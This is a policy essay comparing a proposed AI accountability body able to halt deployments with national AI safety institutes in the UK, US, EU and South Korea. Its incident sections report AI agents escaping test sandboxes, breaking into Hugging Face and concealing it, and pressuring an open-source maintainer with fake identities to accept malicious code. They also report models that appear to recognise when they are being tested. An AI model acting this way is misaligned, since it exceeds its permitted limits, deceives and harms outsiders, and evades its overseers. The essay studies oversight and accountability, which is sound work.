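# An independent AI accountability body with power to halt deployments, compared with national AI safety institutes

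## What an AI accountability body is, and how it differs from a safety institute

An AI accountability body is a public body, created by law, that can demand information from the companies developing advanced AI, judge their conduct and impose consequences on them. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI, usually without legal power over developers. So far governments have mostly built institutes. The UK opened the first in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that they were technical government bodies with a clear mandate on advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

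In autumn 2026 two committees of the UK Parliament called for stronger oversight of AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), wanted a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain, one "with teeth", as Woollacott (2026) put it in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of compulsory incident reports and of any power to halt a deployment.

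### From training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, making images or operating a computer, and it is at or near the most capable level of its time. That level rises as new models are released, so a law that covers frontier models needs a rule for deciding which models count at a given time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make an AI model. They collect and clean an immense set of examples, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, they feed this data through a network of simple processing units, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Each time the model makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections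 between units. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Then, in post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses and train it to refuse harmful requests. Finally, they add other software around it, such as a chat window, web access, and filters that block dangerous questions or answers. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such software. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

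Deployment means making a model available to the public or to selected customers. But a company can also use a model in its own work, before releasing it or without ever doing so. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment and point out that it often involves fewer safeguards. Companies use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they may let the model alter experimental code or launch new training runs, which no outside customer could do. Internal use also produces none of the user complaints, press coverage or independent research that a public product does, so a government knows roughly what the company chooses to tell it.

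Harm can reach outsiders at this stage too. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped the environment where the company was testing them. Once online, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and tried to hide what they had done. The agents were part of an internal evaluation and were not acting on a customer's request.

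An order to withdraw a closed model can still do some good after release, but an open-weight model has to be stopped before its weights are published. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can repair a filter or shut the service down for everyone at once. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its release is irreversible. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved the file can still share it, remove the safeguards with further training, and ignore any corrected version the developer publishes.

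### What accountability requires

Many people use the word "accountability" loosely. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, complained in 2007 that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The later *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into the same steps. Here, the actor is an AI developer and the forum is a public body.

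Developers publish safety reports with new models. Bovens would call this transparency, which a forum needs but which does not amount to accountability. In its report on GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI described its tests and safeguards and concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". This is useful to know, but it is OpenAI's judgment of its own product, addressed to nobody in particular, and a reader who disagrees cannot make OpenAI respond.

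Scholars have argued most about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens disagrees, and holds that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information. Only the possibility is required, so a forum that never punishes anyone may still be holding people to account. Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish an agency but are still good at getting people redress.

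The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document of what is now the AI Security Institute, describes a body that exchanges information with companies voluntarily, so developers have no duty to explain themselves. Staff can question a developer about a model only if the developer has given them access. The institute makes no formal judgement, since its evaluations are not a pass/fail test and it does not set out to designate any system as "safe". It also imposes no consequences, because it "is not a regulator" and takes no responsibility for release decisions.

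Bovens allows that the obligation to explain can be informal or even self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as an example. By that standard, a company that invites an institute to test its model, and feels bound to answer for the results, seems accountable to some degree. But a self-imposed obligation lasts only as long as the company wishes to keep it. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ. The definition of an accountability body therefore includes a basis in law, so that the developer remains answerable even when it would prefer not to be.

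### Four kinds of public body

People who call for "an AI regulator" or "an AI safety agency" can mean quite different organisations. The table compares four kinds with the parts of Bovens's definition and gives a familiar example of each kind.

| Kind of body | Example | Can it oblige a company to explain? | Does it pass judgement? | Can it impose consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing institute | UK AI Security Institute | No, companies take part by agreement | It reports findings, without a pass or fail | No |
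| Standards body | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | No | It writes the yardstick and leaves others to apply it | No |
| Accident investigator | US National Transportation Safety Board | Yes, once an accident has happened | Yes, on the probable cause | No, it makes recommendations |
| Regulator | US Food and Drug Administration | Yes, before and after a product goes on sale | Yes, it approves or refuses | Yes, including stopping a clinical trial |

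An accident investigator is the institution most easily mistaken for an accountability body, because its staff can compel evidence and publish a blunt account of what went wrong. In American aviation, however, a different agency decides whether to act on the investigator's recommendations. A standards body can also have influence, because a law or contract can make its voluntary standards binding, but someone else then enforces them.

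An accountability body in the full sense is a regulator, whatever it is called. Kwon and Casper use two existing regulators to show how far AI is from having one. Drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. The US nuclear regulator has inspectors at nuclear facilities, with real-time access to monitoring data. Both regulators can see what companies are doing well before the public is exposed to it, whereas most legal duties in AI begin at external release.

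The forum that judges an organisation does not have to be the one that punishes it. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and audit offices expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency. A testing institute could in principle work the same way, with a more powerful body acting on its findings. Nobody yet plays that second role in Britain. The government took office in 2024 promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models but, as Rough records, had introduced no such legislation by October 2026. It had acquired powers to make regulations on AI safety, intended chiefly for illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. Ministers have since proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers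 over foreign AI firms*.

### Halt powers, mandatory reporting and citizen input

Three features would set a strong accountability body apart from today's institutes, and each relates differently to the definition.

A halt order is a legally binding instruction to delay, restrict, suspend or withdraw an AI system, or to pause its training. It lets an accountability body impose consequences. Fines would too, but they usually come after the harm, which is little help if the model cannot be recalled. The open question is whether an authority can use halt powers in time, and on evidence that survives a challenge, without also stopping many harmless systems.

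The explanation comes from mandatory reporting, which would require developers to tell the body about incidents serious enough to be reportable under the relevant law, and perhaps also about near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. After the Hugging Face break-in, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the minister thought them adequate. A legal duty to report is worth having if it reveals facts that companies would otherwise have withheld and if the recipients act on the reports, but neither is guaranteed.

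Citizen input fits the definition least well. Its best-known form is the citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lottery who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Bovens insists that consultation and participation are not accountability, because they feed views into a decision beforehand and lack justification, judgement and consequences. An assembly therefore cannot replace a body with powers. It might help such a body decide what standard to apply, because no laboratory test can determine how much risk a society ought to accept. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would leave that decision to Government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research institutions. Supporters of assemblies could answer that the residents who bear the risk should have a more direct say than a general election gives them. The practical issue is whether assemblies'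 recommendations would change the body's decisions and improve them.

### A flaw the developer declines to fix

Suppose an institute tests a model a few weeks before launch and finds a technique that bypasses all of the model's safeguards and gets it to help with serious cyberattacks. The institute tells the developer, which replies that the technique takes unusual skill, that a fix would make the model worse for honest users, and that attackers can get similar help elsewhere. The developer plans to launch on schedule.

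In 2026 the UK institute found a serious weakness in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the institute was unable to verify how well the final version worked. So even when a developer cooperates, testers can remain unsure whether it has fixed the problem.

If a developer won't cooperate, the institute can do little beyond continuing to talk, warning ministers or publishing what it found. A detailed account would instruct attackers and a vague one would persuade nobody, and either might lead the developer not to invite the institute to test its next model. On Bovens's wording, bad publicity is arguably a consequence, which would make the developer accountable much as an agency is to an ombudsman. But an ombudsman's criticism has force partly because a parliament and a minister can take it up and make the agency change course. In a country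 with no frontier AI law, a minister who takes up the institute's warning can only ask the developer to reconsider, and the launch goes ahead if the developer refuses.

An accountability body would begin with the developer's reasons, and could demand the evidence for them. It could ask how rare the skill is, how much worse the fix makes the model, and which other models already give the same help. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar test for open-weight models, called marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. It also warns that small additions can accumulate into a large one. After weighing all this, the body might find the developer's reasons good and let the launch proceed. The developer would still have been held accountable, because it had to justify itself to someone who could have refused.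 Or the body might order a repair, limit the model to selected customers while the work goes on, and test again afterwards.

This is still accountability in Bovens's sense. He describes accountability as retrospective, and although the cyberattacks have not happened, the conduct being judged has. The developer built inadequate safeguards, learned of the flaw and decided to leave it. Bovens also lists a veto among the possible consequences, and accepts that accountability is partly about prevention.

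Small changes make the case harder. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the body has to finish its work before launch, because a later order would not affect copies already downloaded. If the developer plans to use the model only internally, there is no launch to delay, and the body may never learn of the flaw unless someone is required to report it or the body has a right to inspect. The body may also be wrong about the danger. A developer can ignore a safety institute's mistaken advice with little consequence, but it has to obey a mistaken halt order, so it needs a way to contest one.

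## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute is the best place to see how far voluntary testing can go, because it is the oldest body of its kind and probably the richest. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays Bloomberg's description of it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. If the institute fails to get access to a model, a lack of money or skill is unlikely to be the reason.

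### History and place in government

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team that began work in April 2023. It opened as the AI Safety Institute that November, after an international summit at Bletchley Park. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the model for later institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore.

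In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave the institute its present name. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the institute dealt with serious risks to security, such as AI that helps people make chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. Its work did not focus on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias, which Kyle's department handled elsewhere. Kyle also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said the institute would test open and closed models from any country.

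Kyle presented the new name as a better label for what the team had always done, whereas the OECD describes a broader mandate. The institute still studies more than its name suggests, including whether models behave as their developers intend and how AI could influence people's views. But a regulator with the human-rights remit that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants would have to find much of its expertise on discrimination outside the institute.

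No Act of Parliament created the institute. It started as a directorate, a division of a ministry, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government abolished that department in 2026. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now holds posts in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and reports to Parliament on the institute's work from the Cabinet Office. On 30 November, the institute's web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), written by its two directors, still gave the abolished department as the institute's home. Ministers can move, merge or close a directorate without asking Parliament to change the law.

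### Money, staff and publications

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. It also had priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources and more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, confirms an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. That is nearly two years of funding at the existing rate, but the annual increase depends on how many years the money has to cover. The same package includes a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government is therefore asking for help from companies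 whose products the institute examines.

The institute publishes research papers, a report on trends in frontier AI, and software that other testers can use. Some of this is directly useful to a regulator. For example, the institute compared the cyber abilities of open-weight and closed models, and found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model proves good at cyberattacks, the authorities may have about half a year before anyone can download something similar.

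### How a test before release works

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. The institute needs the developer's agreement to get the model. No law fixes how many days the testers have, which version they receive or how much they may learn about its training, so the institute must agree these terms with each company. It works closely with some of them. Google DeepMind has signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute on joint research, and the institute reports that companies give it privileged access to their development methods.

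The testers then decide what to measure. They test a model's safeguards by leaving them on and trying to get past them, but they may need the safeguards off to measure the model's most dangerous capabilities. If filters block every request for help with a cyberattack, testers learn little about how well the model could have carried one out. As a trusted partner, the institute can disable these filters. This is one of the main advantages of cooperation, because an outsider with an ordinary account would see only the public version.

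The institute studies cyberattacks, the strength of safeguards, whether models behave as intended, and whether people can control them if they don't. It also studies whether models can do AI research on their own, copy themselves or manipulate people. It tests cyber abilities on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. The testers give an AI agent (a model that can use software tools over many steps) a task, such as finding a protected piece of data, and let it work on its own. They repeat the task many times because the same model may succeed on one run and fail or do something different on the next.

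The findings go to the developer, to inform its safety decisions, and to policymakers in the UK and allied governments. A developer that disagrees can offer counter-evidence, fix only part of the problem or release the model as planned. It also has no duty to submit a repaired version and wait for a retest, so the doubt that remained about GPT-5.5's safeguards could arise with any model.

### What the testing has achieved

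The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who draw on the former department's annual report. They call the institute "highly effective" and credit it with bringing skilled people into government on lower salaries than companies pay. They also credit it with building Inspect, a free testing tool that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use, including some in the United States.

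These are real achievements, and the vulnerabilities are good evidence that outside testers catch problems developers miss. But a count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how serious they were, how many the developers fixed, or whether any company delayed a release because of them. A regulator would also want that information. The spread of Inspect is easier to interpret because other testers could have chosen a different tool. A common tool also makes it easier for one country to check another's results.

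Voluntary testing has also given the government knowledge that it could hardly have bought. Narayan (2026) argued in a written statement in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* on 12 October 2026 that the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks of their own technology. The institute is the main reason the government doesn't have to, at least for the models the institute is allowed to see.

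### Access withheld in September 2026

In early September Anthropic released a new model, Mythos 5.1, to a set of American organisations without first giving it to the institute. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

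At first this looked like a company's decision, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described it as one. Then on 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had examined them. According to Stan, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and also "Because they're American companies".

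The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan told Parliament that the government had worked with the companies and Washington to "retain" access, and that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report.

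Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's model, since ITPro and Semafor had both covered the missing test by 9 September, more than a month before the reversal. Even 17 days is a long time when testers may have only a few weeks before release. The institute regained access without any new law, so British diplomacy evidently has some influence. But the institute had done nothing to lose that access and had no right to insist on its return.

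A law requiring companies to submit models before selling them in Britain would help the institute much more with a reluctant company than with a reluctant US government. A company that wanted British customers would have a strong reason to comply. However, Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States, so a duty that began with a British release would not have applied to it. The US government can also do more than make requests. Earlier in 2026, Bloomberg reported, it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company under an order like that would have to break one country's rules to comply with the other's.

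Parliament has run into a similar limit. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to ask why the company had removed parts of the report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the missing parts were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. In that letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined to show them to the committee but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White also praised the company's partnership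 with the institute. Anthropic decided for itself what to withhold, though it may well be right that the material is sensitive.

### The July 2026 test

The institute has had a serious failure of its own. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system running a cyber test. They found that AI agents had gone beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, describes what happened.

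The institute had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, and had run its challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being vigilant.

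These numbers do not give a reliable rate of misbehaviour for each model, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and the conditions were unusual. The testers had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the task had no solution within its limits. The error does not explain every case, since some agents acted the same way when they had all the information they needed.

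At the time, the institute could not tell how far the agents had mistaken the outside world for part of the exercise. It later replayed the scenario, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. This weakens the more comforting explanation, that the agents attacked because they thought the target was part of the exercise. Newer Claude models did attack less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

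The institute acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough as they improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) compares the case with three other incidents, in which Claude models got into real systems during tests because a third party had set up the test environment wrongly. The internet connection in those incidents was accidental, whereas the institute had provided it on purpose.

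Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved. The institute also contacted other affected parties. It began searching old tests for similar behaviour and had soon scanned around 40,000 transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute announced tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a new approach to designing tests, and said that most testing could resume. For much of September, then, the institute did not have Anthropic's newest model and was not running its highest-risk cyber tests on other developers' models.

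### Holding the testers to account

Bovens's definition of accountability applies to public testers as well as to companies. The institute is the actor in this case, and it explained its conduct promptly and in detail. It is less clear who the forum was. The institute chose what to disclose. It asked METR for an independent review, and in August the two were still working out its scope. The main consequence was a pause the institute imposed on itself. If a developer had done the same, critics would fairly have called it good transparency and asked who had the power to demand more.

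Ministers and MPs could demand more, because the institute is part of the government and a select committee can question its directors. This gives it some accountability, more than a private testing company would have. But the people whom the agent targeted had no part in the arrangement, and political oversight is a poor way to find out whether a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a test runs, was properly built. An outside investigator with technical staff would be better at that. Suitable reviewers seem to be scarce, since the institute and Anthropic both turned to METR within a few months.

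There is a case for treating testers leniently. If the institute had never connected a capable agent to the internet, it might not have learned that such an agent would deceive real people to complete a task, and it is better to learn this from a government laboratory than from a criminal. Heavy penalties could also encourage testers to choose safe, uninformative tests, or not to report the ones that go wrong. Most of these problems would be avoided if testers instead had a duty to report incidents to somebody outside their organisation and accept an independent investigation. An accountability body would need such a duty even more than the institute does, because it could order developers to hand over models with the safeguards removed, and would probably hold more of them.

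### The lapsed plan for compulsory testing

The institute was supposed to have a basis in law by now. The King's Speech of July 2024 repeated Labour's election promise of binding rules but announced no bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

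Under such a law, a company that had promised to share its models would have been legally bound to do so. The institute would also have had an identity of its own when the government abolished its department. The plan would have made testing compulsory, but the institute would still have had much less power than a regulator and could not have stopped a release.

The plan lapsed in stages. In his statement on the new name, three months after the conference, Kyle praised partnership with the companies and did not mention legislation. In mid-2025 ministers postponed the bill in favour of a wider one that would also cover copyright, but that one did not appear either. The incidents of summer 2026 reopened the question. In its letter of 4 September about the Hugging Face break-in, the House of Commons science committee also asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether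 the government was considering statutory requirements. Less than three weeks later, replying to Byrne's question about the government's approach to regulation, Narayan (2026) wrote that it was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", wording that sets no deadline for a decision.

Since then, the government has looked at adding AI provisions to its cyber security bill, while parliamentary committees have asked for a separate regulator. At the end of November the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a G20 agreement in 2027 and set out four principles, including independent verification. But *The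 UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reported on 1 December that the government was still refusing to commit to new laws.

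## The US centre, the EU AI Office and other national bodies

The US government's testing centre works by agreement with companies, as Britain's institute does, even though those companies are mostly American and the US government might seem better placed to insist on testing. The European Union has gone further by giving its AI Office legal powers over developers. South Korea and China also have compulsory rules, but a ministry or regulator enforces them rather than the body that studies AI safety.

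### The US centre and its three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a reference wiki, puts the institute's initial budget at $10 million and its consortium at more than 280 organisations by the end of 2024. Separately, an executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order on returning to office in January 2025.

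In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Commerce Department kept within NIST. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This second change seems to be mostly in vocabulary, since the centre's duties towards other agencies and foreign governments read almost exactly as they did in 2025.

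The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its duties. The centre helps industry write voluntary standards and makes voluntary agreements with developers. It leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for backdoors, and tracks how American systems compare with those of rivals.

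The US centre must represent American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", a duty with no equivalent in the British institute's published role. The centre therefore looks for dangers in American models and also defends their makers against foreign regulators. A public body can do both jobs honestly, but a regulator in Brussels that received the centre's findings would have some reason to wonder what it had left out.

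### What American developers have agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and the centre renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can test models before release and continue assessing them afterwards. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which is valuable because a proper test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may require secret information.

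By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, a lot for a small office, including some of leading models that had not yet been released. But as with the British count of vulnerabilities, readers can't tell from the total whether any developer changed its plans.

None of this gives the centre a right to test a company's next model. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Tabassi used to be NIST's chief AI adviser, so this is partly an insider's account. Under these terms, a company could withhold its next model from testing without breaking any promise it made about the last one.

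The White House has added more voluntary arrangements. It finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month Trump also asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the pact, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

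The US centre cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, answer a question or delay a release. The federal government as a whole is less restrained. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, describes how the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 days after launch, on national security grounds. Nothing in the centre's published duties would authorise such an order. A bill in Congress would give the centre a role in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

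### Money, leadership and silence

The US centre receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The actual amount may be lower, because the statement accompanying the 2026 budget, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, allows the centre "up to" $10 million. The wiki's figure for March 2024 was also $10 million. Since then, the number of companies with announced agreements has grown from none to five. The size of the centre's staff could not be established.

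The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired them within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre's web page still features an assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that the British institute also studied, but the public learns little from it about the newest American models. Publication matters more for a testing body without powers than for a regulator, because a regulator can act on findings it keeps confidential, while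 the centre has to rely on the developer to act.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, also told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, but as long as the centre doesn't publish, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether anyone has softened a finding.

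### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the EU AI Office in early 2024 within its digital policy department. The office promotes European AI as well as policing it. Its authority comes from the AI Act, an EU law that entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The Act sets two levels of duty for companies that provide general-purpose models. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), all such providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls "models with systemic risk", must also deal with risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations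 (basic arithmetic steps).

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. On 2 August 2026 it gained a set of powers that 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists by their place in the Act:

- Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain access for that purpose.
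- Article 93 lets it require a provider to take corrective measures, which can extend to taking a model off the market.
- Article 101 provides for fines.

This list covers every part of Bovens's definition of accountability. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

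The Act does not, however, make the AI Office a licensing authority like the US Food and Drug Administration. Developers can release a model without the office's approval, and the office has to decide for itself when to look more closely. The law applies to any company that puts models on the European market, wherever it is based, though it would have had little effect on Mythos 5.1 at first.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

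The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office had been "very cooperative" until then, but it now expected providers to have checked which of the Act's categories their models fell into, drafted their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

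The office has also opened a complaints tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These channels could matter as much as the formal requests, because officials have to know what to ask for, and an employee who has seen a worrying internal test can tell them about it. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

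No model evaluation, corrective order or fine under the new powers could be confirmed as of early December 2026. Four months is a short time, and a request for information is a natural first step, so this isn't evidence that the powers have failed. But it means nobody yet knows how the office would act if a large developer refused to cooperate, or how the courts would treat its decision.

The AI Office's capacity is a more immediate concern. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while the British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The comparison is a little unfair, because the British staff also do research that a regulator could leave to others, and the AI Office can bring in outside experts. It can also demand a developer's own test results, which takes less work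 than producing new ones, but someone must still be able to judge whether those results are good. In May 2024, the Commission planned for more than 140 staff across the whole office, but the current total could not be established.

The Hugging Face break-in happened a few weeks before the new powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, and urged the office to be more active. A body with a right to information can still learn of an incident late if it waits for companies to report it.

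The AI Office enforces only part of the Act. National authorities will handle most of the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, and many countries are behind. The deadline for telling the Commission which authority would serve as the single point of contact was August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly done so. The EU has since postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, which gives governments time to catch up. Having one central office in charge of frontier models helps, because it doesn't have to wait for national governments.

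### South Korea: an institute named in law, with powers in a ministry

South Korea has an AI safety institute and a law that imposes compulsory duties, but the institute is not a regulator. It opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory. That law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026 and provides for the institute by name, so a future minister would find it harder to abolish than Britain's.

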